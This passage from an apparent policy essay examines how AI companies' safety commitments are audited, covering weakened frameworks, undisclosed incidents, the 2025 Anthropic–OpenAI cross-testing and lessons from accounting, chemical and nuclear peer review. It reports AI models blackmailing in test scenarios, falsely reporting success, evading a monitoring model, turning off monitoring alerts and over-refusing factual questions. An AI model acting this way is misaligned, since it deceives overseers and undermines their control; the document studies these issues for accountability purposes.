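The 75% figure also leaves out new commitments. Companies added 173 across all the revisions, so additions and strengthenings together slightly outnumber weakenings. The frameworks now contain more commitments, but existing ones have become looser. A simple count gives a new commitment to publish a report the same weight as a lost commitment to pause, even though the first doesn't make up for the second.

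The clearest support for the objection is the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published to satisfy SB 53, shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher says it is much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and lists risk tiers without attaching binding measures to them. If that is right, Anthropic is now legally bound only to vague promises, and its most detailed ones are voluntary. An auditor who checked only the compliance document would probably pass the company.

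Legislators could specify what a framework must contain, so that a company can't escape liability by leaving out the difficult parts. California's nuisance claim, if it succeeds, would also apply to a company that had promised nothing, so keeping quiet offers less protection than it may seem to.

Outsiders also need to know when a promise has changed. Zhu checked whether the companies' changelogs and announcements disclosed each change in the eight revisions that had them. About 30% of the 392 material changes went unmentioned. For another 34%, the company named the general area but didn't make clear what had changed, or in which direction. The companies clearly disclosed only the remaining third or so. They failed to clearly disclose 70% of the changes that weakened a promise, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

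The older version of Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research referred to a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, over the rates of progress from 2020 to 2024. The newer version refers only to "historical rates", without giving auditors a baseline or a multiple. The announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Zhu was the only human coder, and the models that assisted him came from Anthropic, whose policy supplied two of the 12 pairs. The models' separate codings agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but less well on whether the company had announced the change. When he switched models, he still found that most changes weakened commitments.

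SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change, but a paragraph about its general reasons is enough. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every changed commitment and the direction of each change. This would take a company very little work, since it already knows what it rewrote. Anthropic's marked-up copies show every edit, but it didn't publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

### What stays out of sight

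Outsiders can compare published documents, but much of the danger now arises before a model has any public documentation. Companies use new models internally for weeks or months before release, often with fewer safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to this internal use. OpenAI reported that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

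OpenAI nevertheless received the highest grade of any company for risk assessment, a C+. Evidence collection for that grade ended on 3 June. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites that month, and the Hugging Face attack followed in July. The reviewers had correctly identified internal use as a weak spot but had no way of knowing what was happening there.

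Public scrutiny can also miss tests that a company never publishes. If a company runs ten evaluations and reports only the eight with reassuring results, every sentence in its report can still be accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is available.

Incidents are even harder for the public to scrutinise, because a company can disclose only the ones it has noticed. Suppose two companies each lose control of an agent 50 times in a year. The first monitors its agents closely, notices 40 of the incidents and publishes 30. The second notices five and publishes all five. A reader who compares the reports will think the second company is safer, and also more candid, since it has disclosed every incident it knows about. Public criticism of the first company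 would then discourage the monitoring that made its report possible.

A company's sincere statement that it knows of no incidents is weak evidence that there were none, unless readers also know how well the company was looking for them. OpenAI, for example, missed the Hugging Face attack while it was happening. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and even turn monitoring off.

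### Whistleblowers

Employees can see much of what outsiders can't. They may know that a test result never reached the published report, or that a manager approved a release before the evaluations had finished. A precise framework also helps them, because an employee who can point to a clause the company broke has a much stronger complaint than one who feels uneasy about the company's culture. An investigator can learn from even a short tip which records to ask for. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that California's Attorney General has publicly asked anyone with relevant information about OpenAI to come forward.

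Whether employees speak up depends on what they expect to happen to them. Only two of the nine companies in the Index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. The better policies offer anonymous channels and cover breaches of the safety framework, but even they scored at or near zero on how the company investigates reports and checks that its whistleblowing system works. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic also promised not to impose non-disparagement agreements that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

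A company with a good policy can still treat employees badly. The Index's reviewers considered Meta's policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They also found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's records didn't match their policies, and cited an alleged dismissal at OpenAI. An engineer who knows of such cases may raise a concern internally and take it no further, as the Boeing employee did with MCAS.

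Whistleblowers are also an unreliable substitute for routine checks. Most employees see only part of a large company, and some will misread what they see. Nobody can schedule a disclosure to come before a release. Employees can't report an escape that nobody inside the company has noticed, so someone has to search the logs to find those incidents.

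## How AI companies can audit one another

A rival developer can look for faults that employees and outside critics miss. Its staff know which tests a model is likely to fail and which records to ask for, and it has a commercial reason to look hard. In July 2026 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, proposed that competing labs, including Chinese ones, get a week or two to inspect one another's new models before release and warn governments of any dangers. "The competitors can keep each other honest," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks*. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he made a similar proposal in September. Anthropic and OpenAI had already tried mutual inspection on a much smaller scale in 2025.

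### The 2025 exercise

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and on 27 August they published separate reports. Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have replaced all six, so the results are now useful mainly as evidence about the method.

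OpenAI and Anthropic each used the other's API, the interface through which programmers send requests to a model. Both relaxed some of the safety filters around their models because these would have blocked parts of the tests. Their access wasn't quite equal. OpenAI's report quotes the reasoning that Claude models wrote before answering, but Anthropic couldn't use any test that required reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

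Anthropic automated most of its work. A variant of Claude Opus 4 invented situations from 250 starting prompts and played the user in each conversation. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested. The scores for misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When their instructions encouraged compliance, they gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to make bombs or plan a terrorist attack, and a direct request was usually enough. o3 matched or beat Anthropic's models on most tests, although it wrongly refused requests in about 4% of these deliberately extreme conversations, compared with under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. All the models sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional, especially Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

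In other tests, Anthropic placed the models in fictional situations that gave them a reason to blackmail someone. o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had to alter the situations for these two models, so their figures aren't comparable with the other models' figures. Anthropic also tested whether a model could carry out a harmful task alongside an ordinary one without a monitoring model detecting it. Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of that gap to its own software, which didn't preserve a model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

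OpenAI tested whether models obey their instructions, resist manipulation, get facts right and deceive the people they work for:

| Test | What the model faced | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden password | A user tries to trick the model into revealing a password | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden requests, each with about 20 variations | Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
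| Maths tutor | A student tries to get the answer instead of a hint | o3 and o4-mini did very well, and Sonnet 4 with reasoning off easily beat Opus 4 with it on |
| Facts from memory | Short questions, with no web access | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while OpenAI's gave more right answers and more wrong ones |
| Scheming | 13 situations that tempt a model to cheat or lie, each run 100 times | Almost no difference between the companies, with o3 and Sonnet 4 doing best |

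In one of the scheming tests, OpenAI gave a model an impossible programming task and checked whether it falsely reported success. o3 sometimes did, and it often wrote explicitly in its reasoning that it planned to lie. Opus 4 tended to avoid such language even when it went on to deceive.

OpenAI and Anthropic both warned against using these results to rank the models. Each had designed many of its tests around its own models' weaknesses. OpenAI developed nearly all its scheming tests against its smaller reasoning models and wrote its factual questions to be hard for ChatGPT, while Anthropic built its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known faults in mind. Anthropic also made OpenAI's models use software tools through a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with this format in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning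 model, because it didn't work well with Anthropic's testing software.

### What nobody examined

The two companies tested how models behaved, but neither examined how the other decides that a model is ready for release, how well it protects models from theft, or what its staff do with models before release. To conclude from the results that either company was safe would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The companies hadn't agreed on a pass mark, so neither could fail. And because the models were already on sale, a bad result couldn't have delayed their release.

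At the time, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini hoped that such testing would become a "regular practice", and both companies planned to expand it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. Neither seems to have published another round since, but The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that they had discussed one. The South Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* says the proposed contract would have legally bound each company to give the other API access to its commercial models and not to keep the other's data. The deal did not cover unreleased models, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

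Reports conflict on what happened next. SBS says the talks took place in early 2026 and cites a person who wasn't sure whether the companies finalised the deal. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the negotiations as still under way in September. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a report that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Both companies declined to comment.

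Even a signed deal on these terms would not have given Anthropic the right to test the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July, the worst incident of the year, because that model was unreleased. ITPro reported that in November OpenAI offered much deeper access, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, to its four outside assessors, none of which is a competitor.

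### What a second auditor is worth

A rival mainly contributes a different set of tests. OpenAI reported that Anthropic had tested unusual areas beyond those OpenAI prioritised, such as whether a model will leak evidence of wrongdoing to the press. But OpenAI was already working on most of the faults Anthropic found, and it presented those results as confirmation that its research priorities were right.

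In the invented example from the first section, an auditor missed 40% of the firms that broke the standard. Suppose a second auditor of the same quality also examines every firm, and a firm has to pass both audits. If the auditors' errors are independent, the second audit lowers the probability of missing a given violator from 40% to 16% (0.40 × 0.40).

Auditors who use similar methods tend to overlook the same things, however. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the chance that both miss a violator is much higher:

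P(both miss) = 0.40² + 0.5 × 0.40 × (1 − 0.40)

= 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28

If one auditor misses a violator, the other has a 70% chance of missing it too (0.28 ÷ 0.40), compared with 40% if their errors were independent. The table assumes the same correlation between the auditors' mistakes about compliant firms.

| | One auditor | Two, independent errors | Two, correlation of 0.5 | Two, identical errors |
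|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violators that pass | 120 | 48 | 84 | 120 |
| Compliant firms that pass | 665 | 632 | 648 | 665 |
| Chance that a firm which passes is compliant | 85% | 93% | 89% | 85% |

The second auditor catches 72 of the 120 violators that the first one missed if their errors are independent, but only 36 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A less skilled auditor who works differently can therefore be a better choice. One who missed half of all violators, with errors independent of the first auditor's, would bring the joint miss rate down to 20%.

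Frontier developers probably share many blind spots. In their 2025 exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic both used AI models to grade the answers. Apollo Research helped OpenAI design its scheming tests, and someone from Apollo helped arrange the exercise. OpenAI found reasoning from both o3 and Opus 4 that mentioned they might be in a test. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could fool both companies, and adding a third company with similar tests might not help much.

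Nobody has published a measured correlation between two AI companies' auditing errors. The companies could estimate it by planting faults in a test model, searching for them separately, and counting how often both miss the same one. They would need many kinds of fault, because two auditors might miss most of the same jailbreaks but few of the same sabotage faults.

### Why rivals might go easy on each other

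The calculation so far assumes that both auditors are trying to find faults. But a company that exposes a rival's faults this year may face a harsh audit from that rival next year. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this threat would make both companies audit leniently.

In the following invented game, companies A and B audit each other once a year, and each can be lenient or strict. The numbers show how good the result is for each company, with A's first. They don't measure what is good for the public, which would prefer both companies to be strict.

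| | B is lenient | B is strict |
|---|---|---|
| A is lenient | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is strict | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two companies audit each other leniently, both get clean reports and score 3. If both are strict, both have embarrassing faults made public and score 1. If only one is strict, it scores 4 and the lenient company, whose faults are exposed, scores 0.

In a single round, each company does better by being strict, whatever the other does (it gets 4 points instead of 3 if the other is lenient, and 1 instead of 0 if the other is strict). But suppose they expect to continue indefinitely, and each plans to stay lenient until the other is strict, then be strict forever. Their choice now depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a company values a point next year compared with a point this year. A δ of 0.9 could mean that the company is slightly impatient, or that it sees a 10%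 chance that the audits will end.

Lenient every year: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ)

Strict from this year on: 4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Staying lenient is at least as good if 3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ ÷ (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so:

δ ≥ (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 1) = 1/3

Leniency can therefore last even between fairly impatient companies. They don't need a secret agreement, since each only has to notice how the other behaved last time. Making cross-audits routine has a drawback, because a dependable yearly programme raises δ and gives companies a good reason to trade lenient audits, which they have little reason to do in a one-off exercise.

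The result shows only that leniency can last. Permanent strictness is also stable, because a company that turned lenient alone would see its payoff drop from 1 to 0. The game also leaves out pressures on real companies that review one another, as accounting firms and nuclear operators already do. Staff may take pride in finding faults, and a company may struggle to tell whether a clean report was a favour or an honest verdict. The 2025 reports don't look like an exchange of favours, since each company published unflattering findings about the other and some about itself.

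The most direct remedy is to punish leniency. Suppose an outside inspector repeats one audit in ten and imposes a fine equivalent to 20 points on any company that let a serious fault through. If every lenient audit overlooks such a fault, the average fine per lenient audit is 2 points. Mutual leniency is then worth 3 − 2 = 1, no more than mutual strictness, so no company that discounts the future at all would keep it up. With a 10-point fine, the average would be 1 point, and leniency could still last if δ were at least 2/3.

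### Rings, draws and fixed criteria

Companies could also audit in a ring, in which A audits B, B audits C and C audits A. If A is strict with B, B cannot retaliate directly. But if each company becomes strict after receiving a strict audit, B will be strict with C the next year, and C with A the year after.

In the game, being strict always earns the auditor one extra point, and receiving a lenient audit is always worth three. A company that turns strict in this ring immediately gains one point a year, but starting two years later it loses three points a year. Leniency lasts only if 3δ² ≥ 1, so δ must be at least about 0.58 instead of 0.33. In a ring of five, retaliation takes four years to reach that company, so δ must be at least 0.76.

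This is only a modest improvement. If δ is 0.9, the ring would need 12 members before leniency broke down. METR's list of developers with safety frameworks has 12 names, so all of them would have to join. Retaliation could also come much sooner if the reports are public, because C can read that A was strict with B and punish A the next year. That brings the threshold back to 1/3. The public needs those reports, so they can't be kept secret to prevent this retaliation.

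Drawing lots for each round has similar strengths and weaknesses. In a group of six, a company that received a harsh audit has only a one in five chance of drawing the same rival to audit next time, but the other four companies may retaliate on its behalf. The draw would also have to exclude companies with a financial interest in each other. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and booked a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic, according to Ehsan, so it would be a poor choice to audit either. These exclusions might leave few companies, and some would lack the skill to examine the most advanced models. Over several rounds, a draw would also expose each company's secrets to more of its competitors.

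Agreeing on criteria beforehand limits how much a lenient auditor can favour the company it audits. In the network-intrusion example from the section on checkable frameworks, a model fails if it completes at least 24 of 120 tasks. An auditor would have to misreport the logs to pass a model that completed 30, and anyone who repeated the test could expose that. Fixed criteria would also have made the 2025 results easier to interpret. OpenAI suggested more standardised testing software for future rounds.

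But fixed criteria also make a rival less useful as an auditor, because much of its value is that it might try something the other company hadn't thought of. A sensible compromise is to divide the audit into a fixed part, which produces the pass or fail result, and an open part, in which the rival's experts can follow up anything suspicious. A lenient auditor could still do very little in the open part, so the report should state how many hours the experts spent on it and what they tried, much as an audit card would.

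The companies should also commit to a publication date before testing starts, and neither should be able to block the other's report. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI showed each other their results before publishing, to reduce the chance of misunderstandings. This helps catch mistakes, but it also lets companies bargain over awkward passages. There is no sign that Anthropic and OpenAI did so. To rule it out in future, each company could deposit its draft with an outside body before seeing the other's, and that body could then publish every later change.

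Repeat inspections matter more than the other remedies because only they directly test whether the auditor missed something it should have found. Publishing reports doesn't make an auditor more thorough, since a lenient auditor can publish a clean report on time.

### Keeping secrets from a competitor

A cross-audit that covered safety decisions and internal use would reveal some of a company's most valuable information to a competitor, including its training methods and release plans. Even API access carries a risk of distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ehsan points out that a company that reveals its weaknesses bears the commercial cost immediately, while everyone shares the safety benefit. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly can't stay voluntary. That may be true of deep audits, but two companies volunteered for a shallow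 one in 2025.

In early August 2025, weeks after the tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general API access. It said OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard industry practice. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs. Claude* reports that Anthropic promised to keep some access open for benchmarking and safety evaluation, but didn't explain how this would work. A cross-audit contract would need to guarantee access for the whole audit, or a company could end an uncomfortable investigation by accusing its auditor of breaking the rules.

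The proposed 2026 deal included a promise not to keep data, which would have reduced the risk of distillation. Depending on its wording, the promise could also have left the tester without transcripts to support a finding that the other company disputed.

A neutral body could keep the records instead. Suppose company A draws company B to audit in a yearly cross-audit. A's experts write the tests and list the documents they want, such as the minutes of B's last release decision. The neutral body's staff run the tests on B's unreleased model and read the documents on B's premises. They send A the scores and answers to its questions, but not the model's full outputs or B's code. B doesn't see the tests until afterwards, so it can't train its model to pass them. The neutral body stores the transcripts securely for several years in case of a dispute.

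Under this arrangement, A's experts would see only a table of scores, but experts often find faults by noticing something odd in a long transcript. The neutral body could let two or three of them read transcripts on the premises if they agreed not to work on competing models for, say, six months. A might refuse, because people with those skills are scarce and expensive. The neutral body would also need many skilled staff of its own, and once it had enough of them, it might as well conduct the audit itself and use the rivals only as a source of tests.

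Companies don't fully trust neutral outsiders with their secrets either. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared outside evaluators might carry proprietary information to competitors. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express' publication of the story, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once. Under that bar, a neutral body serving several companies would have to keep a separate team for each one. The article also notes that evaluators may need information a company considers a trade secret in order to judge a risk. The contract for a cross-audit should therefore name someone other than the two companies to decide what stays secret.

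Competition law also complicates cross-auditing. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued several AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development. Companies that exchange confidential release plans during an audit could face similar suspicion. A neutral body that received the plans and did not share them would reduce that suspicion.

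### When a rival exaggerates

A competitor may also be too harsh. It could choose the tests its rival is worst at, report the most alarming answers without saying how rare they were, or blame the rival's model for a fault in its own software. The 2025 exercise shows how easily this could happen by accident. In one of OpenAI's tests, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people while sounding professional. OpenAI's automatic grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful ways to choose tenants and explained what fair housing law requires.

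OpenAI checked many answers by hand and reported that such errors were more common for the Claude models than for its own. A less careful competitor could have published the raw scores, and readers would have had little chance of spotting the problem. Anthropic was similarly open about the text format that caused problems for OpenAI's models.

Suppose a hostile auditor examines the 1,000 firms from the earlier example. It misses 10% of the 300 violators but wrongly fails 30% of the 700 compliant firms. It passes 490 compliant firms and 30 violators, so 94% of the firms it passes are compliant. But it fails 210 compliant firms along with 270 violators, so 44% of the firms it fails are also compliant.

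Praise from a hostile rival is therefore stronger evidence than its criticism. This is one reason to take Anthropic's favourable findings about o3 more seriously than similar findings from OpenAI itself. The inference holds only if the two companies aren't trading favours, which is another reason to keep the threat of repeat inspections.

Simple rules would make criticism more reliable too. The audited company could check the testing software for technical faults before the tests begin, without seeing the tasks. The auditor could publish how often each bad result occurred and include the company's reply in the same report. The neutral body could repeat tests whose findings are disputed. It could also record how often each auditor raised false alarms and missed real faults, so that readers could learn which auditors to believe.

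These safeguards would matter more if audits took place before release, as Musk wants, because a rival could then gain several weeks in the market by raising a false alarm the day before a launch. Ignoring the alarm would be risky. Musk argues that a lab which released a model after a rival's warning would face "enormous" liability if something went wrong, Ehsan reports. That liability would push companies to take genuine warnings seriously, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to avoid cross-audits, since a company can't receive a written warning from a rival it hasn't invited in. Ehsan suggests making cross-testing compulsory for everyone, which would remove the advantage of opting out but raise costs for smaller developers. A compulsory scheme could give the neutral body a few days to repeat the test behind any warning, and fine an auditor that couldn't support its claim.

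## What peer review achieved in other industries

AI developers have little experience of checking one another. Older industries have tried to regulate themselves for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. American accounting firms reviewed one another and published the findings. Chemical manufacturers adopted a common code but for years let each company judge its own progress. Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants and keep the ratings confidential.

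### Accounting firms

After a series of accounting scandals in the 1970s, Congress considered regulating audit firms directly, and the profession responded by setting up its own reviews. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national association, required member firms that audited public companies to have a review every three years. Reviewers interviewed staff, read a sample of the firm's working papers and judged whether its quality controls were sound. The AICPA then published their opinion.

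A firm could choose its reviewer, but the AICPA banned two firms from reviewing each other because it feared collusion. The leniency game in the previous section describes the same danger. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, found no breach of the ban among 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003. The reviewer was a single audit firm in 914 of these reviews and a team drawn from several firms in the rest.

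Critics still thought the reviewers were trading favours. The board that oversaw the scheme reported in 2002 that many people summed it up as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours". If the critics were right, clients had little reason to pay attention to the reviewers' opinions. Hilary and Lennox tested whether clients did pay attention by counting the public-company clients that each firm gained and lost in the 12 months after its review.

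| Reviewers' opinion | Firms | Firms with a net gain of clients | Firms with a net loss | Average change in clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | 13.2% | 6.4% | +3.5% |
| Some weaknesses, none serious | 507 | 14.0% | 13.8% | −0.3% |
| Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | 4.9% | 29.3% | −6.8% |

Clients seem to have learned something new from the reviews. The opinions had no significant link with firms' gains and losses of clients in the year before publication, which suggests that clients weren't already leaving the firms they knew to be bad. Clients also responded to weaknesses they couldn't have seen for themselves, such as faults in a firm's internal controls, but not to visible ones.

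Peer review opinions also seem to have reflected the quality of firms' audits. Firms with clean opinions were less likely to have clients that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had cited for materially misleading accounts. The SEC may have used the opinions to decide whom to investigate, which would weaken this evidence. Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009) avoided that problem in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?* by using private data from a company that insures audit firms. Firms with poor reviews tended to overwork their staff and accept risky clients, according to a summary in *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010). But *Auditing the auditors* also cites a study by Gunny and Zhang that found no significant link between peer reviews and the quality of clients' reported earnings.

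Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers gave less favourable opinions when they competed with the firm under review. They counted two firms as competitors if both were national or if their offices were within 50 miles of each other. A reviewed firm could object in a letter to the AICPA, but none of the firms in the sample did. This suggests that competitors were finding real faults and that other reviewers were not reporting some of them. The finding is encouraging for cross-audits between AI companies, which would nearly always involve competitors.

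One weakness was that firms chose their own reviewers, so a reviewer who wanted to be hired again had a reason to be lenient. Lennox and Pittman looked at 907 cases where they could identify a firm's next reviewer. Of the 26 firms whose last review had found serious weaknesses, 18 (69%) changed reviewer, compared with 283 (32%) of the other 881. There is only weak evidence that switching got firms better opinions.

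The AICPA also barred reviewers from examining any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, so they missed some of the audits most likely to be bad. If AI companies adopted that rule, a rival reviewing OpenAI today could not examine the Hugging Face attack, because California is suing over it.

These results mostly describe small firms. Half the firms in Hilary and Lennox's sample had 25 staff or fewer, and the typical firm had one public client. Only seven were national. Hilary and Lennox left out an eighth, Arthur Andersen, because its review finished as its largest scandal was breaking.

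### Arthur Andersen and the public board

Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts and filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. That month Deloitte & Touche, one of Andersen's main competitors, gave Andersen a clean peer review. Shortly afterwards Andersen admitted shredding documents about its work for Enron.

Deloitte may have given Andersen a clean opinion in good faith. A peer review produced a single opinion on a whole firm from a sample of its work, so an honest reviewer could easily have missed one disastrous audit among thousands. But a reader who relied on that opinion would have been badly misled about the audit that mattered most. A favourable verdict on a whole AI company could hide one dangerous model in the same way.

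In 2002 Congress took oversight of public companies' auditors away from the profession and gave it to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its inspectors don't work for audit firms, the firms can't choose them, and public companies pay for the board through a compulsory fee. It inspects firms with at least 100 public clients every year and smaller ones every three years. The previous oversight board was much weaker. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants funded it, and withdrew the money during a dispute over the board's authority.

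The new inspectors were more independent, but their reports were less useful to clients. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 reports published up to the end of 2007 and found no significant link between the faults in a report and the clients a firm then gained or lost. They attributed this to two omissions from the board's reports. By law, the board must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months, and it gives no overall grade. Clients had responded mainly to these two kinds of information in the old peer reviews. The reports also tended to appear about eight months after the inspectors finished their visit.

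A scheme can improve audits even if clients learn less from it. Lennox and Pittman cite research suggesting that audit quality rose after 2002. In an early batch of 316 reports on small firms, 22 disclosed that the inspection had led a client to correct its published accounts. Forty-seven small firms gave up auditing public companies in 2002 and 2003, mainly to avoid the board's scrutiny, and investors were probably better off without some of them.

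The board also used the peer reviews it had replaced. Among the firms it inspected in 2004 that had an earlier peer review, 12% had received one of the two worst opinions. That share fell to 3% in 2005 and to zero in 2006 and 2007, so the board seems to have inspected the firms with the worst opinions first. A future AI regulator with few inspectors could use cross-audit reports to decide which organisations to inspect first.

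### Chemical manufacturers

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the whole industry's reputation, because most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

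At first the scheme relied on peer pressure, without peer review. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result. The code on pollution required continuing reductions but did not say how large they had to be. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, says a company could have met the code by using less office paper. The association could expel members but had not expelled any for breaking the code. Its approach, which one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", was to embarrass offenders at meetings.

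King and Lenox could test whether this worked because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. They compared 3,606 plants owned by members and non-members, using data up to 1996. To add up emissions of different chemicals, they gave more weight to those for which a smaller spill would require emergency action, so one pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a chemical with a 5,000-pound limit. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that.

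Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and after 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members. In the main company-level comparison, the yearly rate at which companies cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about two for members once the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that membership was a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless companies look alike and reduced the pressure on the careless ones. Privacy seals had the same problem.

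The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than the evidence that membership brought no benefit. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left, however, so that test relied on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

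Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also found that plants reported changes in output inconsistently in the data King and Lenox used. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the official form. They also tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join, using facts about a company's other plants that should affect its decision but not pollution at the plant being studied. An early draft found no reduction in pollution on average, but the final version, published in 2013, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

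Responsible Care may have reduced accidents, but the evidence is fragile. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the programme cut serious accidents at members' plants by 69%, from 4.3 to 1.3 a year for every 100 plants. The estimate passes only a loose test of statistical significance and depends on a correction for which companies joined. Without that correction, members had more accidents than non-members (1.6 against 1.1).

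If peer pressure does more to prevent accidents than to cut pollution, the likely explanation is self-interest. An accident costs the company money through lawsuits and insurance, and managers can often prevent one by paying more attention. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment and may bring the company no return. Peer pressure between AI developers might similarly do more to prevent the theft of their models, which would hurt them directly, than to prevent harm that falls mostly on others.

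The association addressed the most obvious weakness by making outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no significant effect on accidents.

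An outside certifier can confirm that a company follows a standard but can't make the standard more demanding. That is probably why certification made so little difference, and laws that let AI companies write the promises their auditors will check risk the same result. The trade group, now the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that its members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without a matching figure for non-members, readers can't tell whether the programme contributed to the cut.

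### Nuclear operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other operators visits each plant. They watch the crews at work, examine equipment and records, and interview staff. INPO then gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (the best) to 5.

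INPO does not publish its plant ratings, but the industry's chief executives learn how their plants compare when they meet each year. An executive whose plant has done badly must therefore face peers who know the result and understand what it means. A bad rating can also cost an operator money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own together, considers the ratings when it sets premiums. It also requires its members to belong to INPO.

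Each operator has a stake in the safety of the others' plants, as the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, suggests. The operators share the cost of damage through their joint insurer. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, they would all have to contribute to victims' compensation if claims from a severe accident at any one plant exceeded that plant's own insurance. Another meltdown could also turn the public against every reactor in the country.

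INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has its own inspectors and can fine an operator or close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator who ignores INPO therefore knows that INPO may report it to the NRC.

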